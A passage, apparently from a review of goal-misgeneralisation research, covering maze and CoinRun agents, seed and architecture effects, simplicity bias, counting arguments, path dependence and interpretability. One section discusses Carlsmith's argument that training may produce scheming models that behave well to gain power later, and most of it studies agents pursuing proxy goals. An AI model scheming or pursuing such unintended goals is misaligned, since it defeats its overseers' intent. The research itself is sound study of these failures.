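A more encouraging result came from restricting the cheese to a region around the corner in training. Domain randomisation did poorly for every size of region, but the regret-based methods increased the number of levels with moved cheese, and in some cases their agents learned to find it anywhere in the maze. So an adversary can sometimes help an agent generalise even when the training levels cover only part of the variation it will meet later.

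### Situations nobody thought to include

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose. In practice, an adversary can increase the share of distinguishing levels only if it can sample or create them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese away from the corner. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL had none to copy, and the agents learned the proxy. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels.

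For this to work, the designers had to let the cheese's position vary, but they didn't have to identify the corner as a proxy. If a CoinRun level generator can vary only platforms and enemies, no search through its levels will find one with the coin in the middle. Designers can add only those situations distinguishing the intended goal from a proxy that a person or an algorithm can find. A larger space of levels is more likely to contain such situations, but it is also harder to search.

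Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the search will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system should also be a more capable adversary. This is plausible where a good simulator or learned model of the world can produce the relevant situations. It is less reassuring about features of deployment that the simulator leaves out.

The method also assumes that the reward function is correct on the unusual levels it finds. This is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach cheese, but in more complicated tasks, reward functions are often wrong in unusual cases. An adversary that looks for high regret would concentrate training on those cases and teach the agent to pursue the wrong goal. For settings where every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help when it meets something unfamiliar.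 A CoinRun agent would have to recognise that a coin in the middle of a level is unfamiliar enough to ask about.

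## How much depends on the architecture and the random seed?

When the reward function and the training levels don't distinguish between two goals, the network's architecture, the training algorithm and chance determine which one the agent learns. Chance enters through the random seed, a number that fixes the random draws in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the choice of training levels.

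### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. When it could reach the gem without going through the red line, the mouse went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). It seemed to have learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines. The researchers reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

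A preference for colour over shape would make sense, because colour is already in the pixels, whereas the network has to compute shape from them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reproduce the result and found a problem with the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent probably couldn't see the line.

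They built a simpler version in which the maze is always 5 by 5, has no dead ends, and contains lines and gems in pure colours that survive the shrinking. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

The researchers measured each agent's capability by the average number of steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96. They measured an agent's preference by the proportion of runs in which it reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When one object was invisible, agents still stepped on it in about 20 per cent of runs, so the researchers counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

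The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which replicated the original finding, though several capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. From this test alone, an observer would conclude that some agents had learned to pursue a shape and others a colour, although they differed only in their seeds. With 1,000 levels per agent, chance would rarely shift a measured preference by more than about 3 percentage points, so it doesn't explain the differences between agents.

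### Three colour channels

The explanation lies in how the agent receives the image, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green with no blue. The researchers trained 100 more agents on a plain black background, where the channels are easiest to follow:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
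| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. Given a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on green can't see the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent can see both objects and may choose the line for its shape. An agent that relies on red should do the opposite in each test, so neither agent has a general preference for colour or for shape.

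The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why agents trained in them reacted so differently to red and green lines. On black backgrounds, the two tests did give much more similar results.

They also checked the explanation agent by agent. They offered each agent a red line and a green line, which differ only in colour. The agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. They then used each agent's preference to predict how often it would choose the yellow gem over the red line. A linear fit had an R² of 0.56, meaning that it accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents. This is useful for one simple test, but it leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably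 learned something about shape as well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one colour channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to agree, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this. They claim only that the channels account for part of the original behaviour, which the evidence supports.

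### One agent in 500

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair, and searched the results for unusual agents.

Only one of the 512 agents was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, and one capable agent had no colour preference.

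One case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of how common such agents are, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also picked out the unusual agents after looking at many measurements, and some agent will always be the most extreme on each. But if one training run in 500 produces a certain goal, a researcher who repeats the training 100 times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it.

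Seeds can affect skill just as much. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports repeated training runs on an 8 by 8 grid, with the same environment, architecture and update rule. Two runs had training success rates of 36 and 37 per cent, and both reached 48 per cent towards the end. In evaluation, the first succeeded 64 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent. Across all seeds, success ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent. These figures measure how often the agents reached the goal they were given, but not what they pursued when they missed it.

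The same thing happens outside reinforcement learning. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained the same models with different seeds in several fields and got equal scores on ordinary test data but different behaviour on unfamiliar data. Training had left a choice open, which is called underspecification, and the seed settled it. We can expect retrained agents to disagree wherever this happens, but we can't infer from underspecification alone which choice will be the most common.

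### What "simple" means for a network

To predict the most common choice, we need to know the network's inductive bias. One candidate is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple solutions. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue for this bias using the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Some functions are produced by far more settings than others, and they argue that simple functions are produced by the most. If training picks more or less at random among the settings that fit, the network should usually learn the goal that the largest share of those settings produces.

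A small example shows how this works. Suppose a network gives each object a score of

w₁ × red + w₂ × green + w₃ × line

and goes to the object with the higher score. Red and green are 1 or 0. Line is 0 for a gem and s for a line, where s is how strongly the network registers shape. Training requires only that the yellow line score more than the empty floor, which scores 0. We draw the three weights from a bell curve centred on zero and keep every set that passes.

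When s, the strength of the shape signal, is 0.5, about 65 per cent of the surviving networks prefer a yellow gem to a red line, but only about 32 per cent do when s is 2. Changing s therefore changes which goal is more common, even though the reward, the objects and the possible goals stay the same.

However, training doesn't draw weights at random. If the weights start at zero and every update strengthens the response to the yellow line, they grow in the proportions 1, 1 and s, as in the two-feature example. The gem's score and the red line's score are then in the ratio 2 to 1 + s², so the network always prefers the gem when s is below 1, instead of 65 per cent of the time. Mingard and colleagues compared ordinary training with such random draws and found that mostly the same functions were likely under both. They tested classification tasks with fixed data, so the similarity may be weaker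 in reinforcement learning.

The example also shows why "simple" has to mean simple for the network. A person thinks of yellow as one property, but the maze agents received it as two numbers, and "bright in the green channel" was simpler for them. A bias measured in one set-up also may not carry over to another. Brown and Young found that shape outweighed colour in a different maze.

Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *Scheming AIs*, complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope explain that if we define a simple solution as one with a short description, in a language that gives short descriptions to likely solutions, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. The phrase "easier to learn" has the same problem in CoinRun.

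Shortcut learning, a term from Geirhos and colleagues, means relying on a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, such as snow in the background of the photographs used to teach a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. The theory predicts that a model will use the most readily available cue, whether or not it is relevant to the task. This fits the maze agents, which relied on raw colour channels, but it doesn't predict which of two equally available channels an agent will use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as a similar problem in which the shortcut is a reward function rather than a policy.

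*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of complexity that doesn't depend on human descriptions. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how learning trades accuracy against complexity. The theory measures complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, so a simple policy is one with a small λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with regret below a small tolerance is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power λ. Making the tolerance ten times stricter leaves a tenth of the volume if λ is 1, but a thousandth if λ is 3.

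In the standard form of the theory, after n samples the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ log n

In the original CoinRun levels, going right and going to the coin both have zero regret, so the first term vanishes and training favours the goal with the smaller λ, however long it lasts. If the coin has moved in 2 per cent of the levels, the first term for going right is roughly 0.02n, counting a missed coin as a regret of 1. This grows faster than log n, so training must eventually favour going to the coin. The theory accounts for both the failure and the remedy, but we would need to measure λ for each goal to predict the failure.

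Elliott and colleagues prove their result for an idealised, Bayesian form of learning. The result suggests that ordinary training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They observed this in a grid world, where regret fell in sudden steps as λ rose. The experiment supports the predicted order of learning, but doesn't test which of two equally rewarded goals an agent will learn.

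### Counting the goals that fit

Another approach is to count the goals that would fit the training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI whose training labels are always correct. The AI may learn to predict the correct label, or the label that a human engineer would give. The paper includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation. The counting argument is an attempt to estimate how likely this is by comparing how many goals of each kind would fit.

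Carlsmith applies a counting argument to scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. We could argue in the same way that a CoinRun agent is unlikely to want the coin, because the coin is only one of many things that coincided with reward.

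Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. A function that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the rest of the 100 million possible sums. Almost all the functions that fit the training data are therefore useless on new sums, yet the trained network gets many new sums right. Wider networks can represent more of these useless functions, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

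Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks like this, and their weights were close to those that ordinary training finds. On a task where guessing would get 50 per cent, the bad networks scored below 53 per cent on new data, while an ordinary one scored 98.5 per cent. So training doesn't choose at random from the functions that fit.

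Defenders of counting arguments answer that, instead of functions, we should count something closer to what training selects, such as weight settings or algorithms. On this view, counting solutions is much the same as measuring their simplicity, because a goal that takes three fewer bits of the weights to specify than another has eight times as many settings. This is a better argument, but to use it we need to know the network's own prior, which is the probability of each solution before the training data rule any out. In the example with three weights, counting the two goals gives each of them 50 per cent. Counting weight settings gives the gem 65 or 32 per cent, and following the updates from zero makes one goal certain.

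The addition example also doesn't show which of several genuine patterns a network will learn. The new sums were of the same kind as the training sums, so any network that had learned a genuine pattern, rather than memorised answers, would get them right. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" are both genuine patterns, and agents that learned either would do equally well on new levels with the coin at the end. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as humans want, but their evidence supports only a bias towards patterns over memorised answers. It doesn't show that a network will prefer the intended pattern to another that fits equally well, and the CoinRun agents learned to go right instead of to the coin.

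The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses a paradox from geometry to show how much depends on what we count. If an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose, and this is also true when we choose a goal at random.

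One commenter objects that the intended goals would be a tiny part of almost any reasonable space of goals, unless we built the space to favour them. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet selection often leads to legs. The author still accepts counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles how training works. That seems right. When many goals fit, we have good reason not to assume that the agent learned the intended one, but we can't work out the odds from the number of goals.

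### Comparing architectures on the same reward

Training different networks on the same reward and levels, and recording which goal each one learns, would directly show how much the architecture matters. Very few studies have done this, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to focus mainly on this comparison.

The closest evidence is indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor in their CoinRun agents ran through a wall to which the critic assigned a high value, and they concluded that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. But the critic learns to predict reward and the actor learns to choose actions, so they might have learned different things even with identical networks.

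Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same basic network and PPO throughout, but their extra copies of the dish's position show that the encoding of the input alone can change how an agent generalises. Brown and Young used one architecture, one algorithm and a single seed for each agent, and they attribute the stronger effect of shape to their choice of image-processing network. They list other architectures and algorithms as future work.

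Recent comparisons of architectures measure performance rather than the learned goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares five kinds of network memory under several versions of the reward, with and without a bonus for exploring. With sparse reward and no bonus, an index of the gap between the architectures was only 0.024 in one task. Adding a bonus raised it to between 0.17 and 0.19. With a less sparse reward, the index was 0.196 even without a bonus. The effect of architecture on performance therefore depends on the reward, and its effect on the learned goal may well depend on it too.

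The missing experiment would need many seeds. Suppose 60 per cent of the agents with one architecture learn to pursue the gem, and 40 per cent of those with another. With ten agents of each kind, the expected result is six against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 of each, the expected difference is almost three times its standard error. Those 200 training runs would take about 130 hours of computing time in the simplified maze and about 8,000 in the original.

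## Can the learned goal be forecast from the order of training?

Two agents with the same architecture and the same final reward function can also generalise differently because of what they learned earlier. Path dependence is how much a trained network's behaviour depends on the course of its training, including the order of its tasks. In the two-feature example, an agent that first trained with only the coin in view kept following it afterwards, and Turner's diamond plan relies on a similar effect. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses worlds of high and low path dependence separately, because researchers don't understand inductive biases well enough to say which one we live in.

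Brown and Young measured path dependence in small maze agents and then used a description of each agent's training pipeline to try to predict what the agent would pursue.

### Twelve goals and 276 choices

Brown and Young trained 298 agents in mazes, each an 8 by 8 grid in which every square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as an image and learns, through PPO, to reach an object such as a red cross. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Some agents trained on a single goal. Others trained on one goal and then, starting from the resulting weights, on another. Some pipelines also included a distractor, a second object in the maze that wasn't the goal.

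An agent that has only pursued red crosses might have learned to pursue red things, crosses, or some mixture of the two. To find out which, Brown and Young gave every agent choices between two objects. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached one object, the other, or neither within 200 steps.

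They then summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess players use for ratings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means the agent picks A ten times out of eleven. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent tends not to pursue that object.

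One score per object can't describe an agent that prefers the red cross to the blue ring, the blue ring to the black plus, and the black plus to the red cross. But when Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So it is reasonable to say that the agents valued some objects more than others, at least as a description of their choices.

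### What carried over from the first goal

Shape generally affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black objects generalised by shape.

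Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage pipelines when they compared them with pipelines whose first goal had some other feature. Agents whose training covered more features also pursued more of the 24 objects.

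When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage affected what the agent learned in the second. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the result considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

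The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward often fell when the rewarded goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it didn't fall, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that already reaches the red cross by pursuing red barely learns to value crosses, which is another example of gradient starvation. Animal psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

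### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting all this, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with ten latent values, one for each colour and shape. It then simulates training on those ten numbers. The value of an object is

v = φ · S w

where φ is a list of ones and zeros marking the object's features, w contains the latent values, and S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. The diagonal entries of S control how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. The others allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. In a maze with only one object, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), so an object with a value of zero has a probability of 50 per cent.

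In each stage, the simulation adjusts w to increase

J = p + τ h(p)

Here p is the probability of reaching that stage's goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The number τ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the goal's value would rise forever.

The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv because v is the log-odds of reaching the goal. The full gradient for the latent values is

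(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Training therefore stops when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value stops at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81 per cent of the time.

The first two factors in the gradient are single numbers, so they affect only the size of each step. The direction, Sᵀφ, stays the same throughout the stage. The latent values that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane (a line for two latent values, a plane for three). Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so each stage moves the latent values to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. Values from an earlier stage persist because a projection changes the latent values as little as possible. If there is a distractor, the update also pushes away from the distractor's features, and the path is no longer a simple projection.

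For example, suppose every shape has a saliency of 2 and every colour a saliency of 1, features don't affect each other, and all the latent values start at zero. The goal is a red cross. The latent value for "cross" grows twice as fast as the one for "red", and S also gives it twice the weight, so the shape contributes four times as much to the object's value as the colour does. A blue cross therefore ends up with 4/5 of the value of the red cross, and a red ring with 1/5. In the two-feature agent, a feature's contribution also depended on the square of its strength.

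We can continue the example with a second stage. In the table, 1 stands for the value at which training stops.

| Feature | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.20 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 0.80. A fifth of that goes to "red" and the rest to "cross", which reaches 0.64 instead of the 0.80 it would have had without the first stage. The value of "diamond" doesn't change, so the agent now values the red diamond at 1.16 and the red cross at 1.00, and slightly prefers its old goal to the one it trained on last. If the first stage had used a blue diamond instead, the two stages would change separate latent values and their order wouldn't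 matter.

### Where the saliency matrix comes from

We chose the saliencies in our example, but Brown and Young estimated theirs. They simulated the pipelines, compared the predicted choices with the agents' actual choices, and adjusted the matrix S to reduce the difference. The model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in S, plus τ and a common starting point for the latent values.

The fitted strengths, on the scale that includes the squaring, are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 each for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Shape therefore counts more than colour on average, but the diamond is weaker than red or blue, which explains why the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things. Repeating the first example with the fitted matrix, again starting from zero, gives the blue cross about 63 per cent of the red cross's value and the red ring about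 25 per cent.

The saliency matrix gives the relative strengths of the features for the maze agents, information that Turner and Soares lacked for the diamond plan. The matrix comes from observing hundreds of trained agents with the same architecture. Someone who has it can make a forecast for a new pipeline without running or inspecting the new agent, but couldn't do so from the description of the pipeline alone.

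### Does the order matter much?

Brown and Young compared their model with several variants. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes match the observed ones and grows as they move apart. The middle column below gives the error on pipelines they left out when fitting the model. The last column gives the error on two-stage pipelines when they fitted the model only to single-stage ones.

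| Model | Error on held-out pipelines | Error on two-stage pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Simultaneous: ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Quadratic: adds values for pairs of features, but has a diagonal S | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Diagonal S: no effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless: uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

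When Brown and Young fitted the models to all the data and looked at pairs where the agent had a clear preference, the full model correctly predicted the agent's choice 87.7 per cent of the time. The simultaneous variant, which knows both goals but not which came first, was right 87.1 per cent of the time, and the memoryless variant, which knows only the final goal, 77.3 per cent. Knowing both goals therefore improves forecasts of these agents' choices much more than knowing the order does. Brown and Young acknowledge that order explains a relatively small part of the variation, and add that their model may not fully capture its effects.

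Averages may understate the effect of order in the cases where it matters. Order can't affect agents trained in a single stage, and only 60 of the 132 ordered pairs of different goals from the 12 training objects share a colour or shape. The full model's advantage was larger on the two-stage pipelines, though that comparison also changed which agents Brown and Young used for fitting. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025), a mathematical study of a linear model, also finds that the effect of order depends on how similar the tasks are. However, it measures error across all the tasks, which doesn't show which goal a network would pursue.

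The two-stage results are the most encouraging for prediction. A model fitted to agents with one goal each had about half the error of equal guessing when predicting agents that had trained on two goals. A model fitted to pipelines without distractors also did well on pipelines with them, with an error of 0.154 against 0.366 for equal guessing. If these results hold more widely, researchers could measure the effect of each training stage separately and forecast their combined result, which would take much less training than running every combination.

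### What the maze model leaves out

The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. To measure how much error this assumption adds, Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices. The error was 0.092 with a separate value for each object and 0.125 with a separate value for each feature. The full model, which predicts the values from the pipeline, had an error of 0.151 on the same data. Adding up features therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.092 and 0.151, and predicting the values accounts for the rest. The directly fitted values use thousands of adjustable parameters, which probably fit some of the noise too.

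Colour and shape fit this assumption fairly well. The game with keys and chests would not, because the value of a key depends on how many keys the agent already has and how many chests remain, and a sum of visible features can't represent that dependence.

All the agents shared one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, so another network would need at least a new saliency matrix. Each agent was also trained with only one random seed. Having many similar pipelines averages out some of the variation between seeds, but it doesn't show how much of a particular agent's behaviour is due to its pipeline rather than to its seed. The seed can matter, since retraining Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents with other seeds changed what they pursued.

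No pipeline had more than two stages. In the simulation, each stage changes only what is needed to make the new goal valuable enough, but a real network might gradually forget its first goal over ten stages. Brown and Young also suggest that much longer training could reduce the influence of both salient features and earlier values.

### Early training and the loss of plasticity

Other research on path dependence has mostly measured how well agents learn, rather than which goals they pursue. For example, a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data, tends to decline during training.

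In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues showed an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They collected 100 data points, updated the network on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps. In a second experiment, an agent updated nine times per step performed poorly. A new network that started with this agent's collected data soon did well, so the data were good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them. Periodically resetting some or all of the network's layers, while keeping the stored data, improved results on both Atari games and simulated robots.

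In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a dataset and altered the data during the first 1,000, for instance by giving images wrong labels and gradually correcting them. After the remaining 1,500 passes through the correct data, accuracy on the training images was almost the same as without the alteration, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well on the training data but generalise differently because of differences in the data they saw much earlier.

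Their explanation is that a network reuses old features when they are good enough for the new data, and so never learns better ones. They tested this by training networks on altered data and checking how useful the resulting features were for the correct task. When a classifier built on those features got about 30 per cent of new images right, further training on correct data brought the network close to normal performance, but when it got around 60 per cent right, the network ended up clearly worse than normal. Nearly useless features did little harm because the network replaced them. Similarly, in the mazes, an earlier goal hindered new learning only if it shared a feature with the later one.

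An agent's experience changes during training even if its environment doesn't, because what it sees depends on its behaviour. Igl and colleagues therefore periodically replaced a PPO agent's network with a fresh one trained to copy it. In Climber, a platform game, this improved scores on new levels without improving them on the training levels.

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small grid mazes. In one experiment, the agents got 100 new mazes in every round. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents whose weights were reset each round. The reward function and the distribution of mazes stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from the agents' history.

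Several remedies that Juliani and Ash tested keep the weights small or pull them back towards their initial values. If an agent's earlier goals persist through the same mechanism, these remedies should also weaken those goals, which would give designers some control over path dependence. The experiments didn't test which goals the agents went on pursuing. One could test this prediction by training Brown and Young's two-stage agents with and without such a remedy, then offering them the first goal again.

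A list of goals in order also omits details that affect plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding noise to simulated control tasks could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones. The loss was greatest early in training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that plasticity loss in PPO depends on how widely the policy's actions vary. A saliency matrix fitted at one level of noise and exploration may therefore give worse forecasts at another, even for the same goals in the same order.

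## Does looking inside the network help to predict its behaviour?

Brown and Young had to observe hundreds of agents before they could predict what a new one would pursue. A researcher with only one agent, but all its weights, can instead try to work out how the network makes its decisions, an approach called interpretability. If researchers could find an agent's goal inside its network, they might be able to predict what it would do in untested situations.

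Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was placed at random in the 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze, and the agent learned to reach it in nearly every episode. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it by on the way to the top right.

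### What three distances predict

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent has no choice to make. Mini and colleagues therefore used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They predicted the agent's choice from the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes they hadn't used to fit the model, their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using these features removed more than a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent draws its moves at random from the policy's probabilities.

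Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. The layout of the maze helps to predict whether the agent goes for the cheese or the corner. It wouldn't help if the agent always pursued the same one or chose between them at random. In one maze, the agent went four squares out of its way for cheese fairly near the corner. In another, it ignored cheese that was only two squares away but far from the corner.

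This fits shard theory, and Turner, who supervised the project, counts it as strong evidence for the theory. But a single rule that weighs how near the cheese is against how far it is from the corner would explain the choices just as well, and the statistical model is such a rule.

The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain if the agent simply maximises reward. Discounting depends on the number of steps, so walls between the agent and the cheese should matter only if they make the route longer. Yet when two pieces of cheese were the same number of steps away, the agent was more likely to go to the one closer in a straight line. Shard theory had led Turner to expect this, and he proposed testing for it before the project began. The evidence isn't entirely secure, because the group reports in the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, its earlier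 forum post about the agent, that straight-line distance didn't help to predict the agent's behaviour in some analyses of a second set of 10,000 runs.

In the same comments, Turner argues that the results refute the common view that reward selects the goal and inductive bias only breaks ties. Even in training, going to the corner often meant missing the cheese, so on this view the agent should have learned to always seek the cheese. But, as we saw earlier, an agent that heads for the corner first loses very little reward if it then takes the nearby cheese. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that training must produce a single, simple goal, but not against the idea that it produces policies that score well.

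### Eleven channels that track the cheese

When a network processes an image, each of its units outputs a number called an activation. About halfway through, the maze network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese when it moved.

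They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both, the move changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but they must also carry some other information, because the move sometimes changed even when the cheese's position was the same.

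The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation. In channel 55, one of the 11 channels, the cheese normally produces values of around 0.6. When they set one activation in this channel to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right. Turner roughly estimated that edits to about 11 activations succeeded 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right.

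To compare edits, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this came to 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are averages per move, not success rates. With a probability of 0.695 for each correct move, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

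### Forecasts made before the results

Results like these can seem obvious in hindsight. Turner's group tried to guard against this by recording predictions during the project and, before publishing anything, inviting others to do the same. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) described the agent's reward, training mazes and architecture, and asked readers to post probabilities for a long list of questions. The table gives some of their answers.

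| Question | Readers' forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other things being equal, is the agent more likely to take cheese that is closer to the top right square? | 90% (one reader) | Yes |
| Is it more likely to take cheese that is closer to the decision square in a straight line? | 70% (one reader) | Yes, though not in every analysis |
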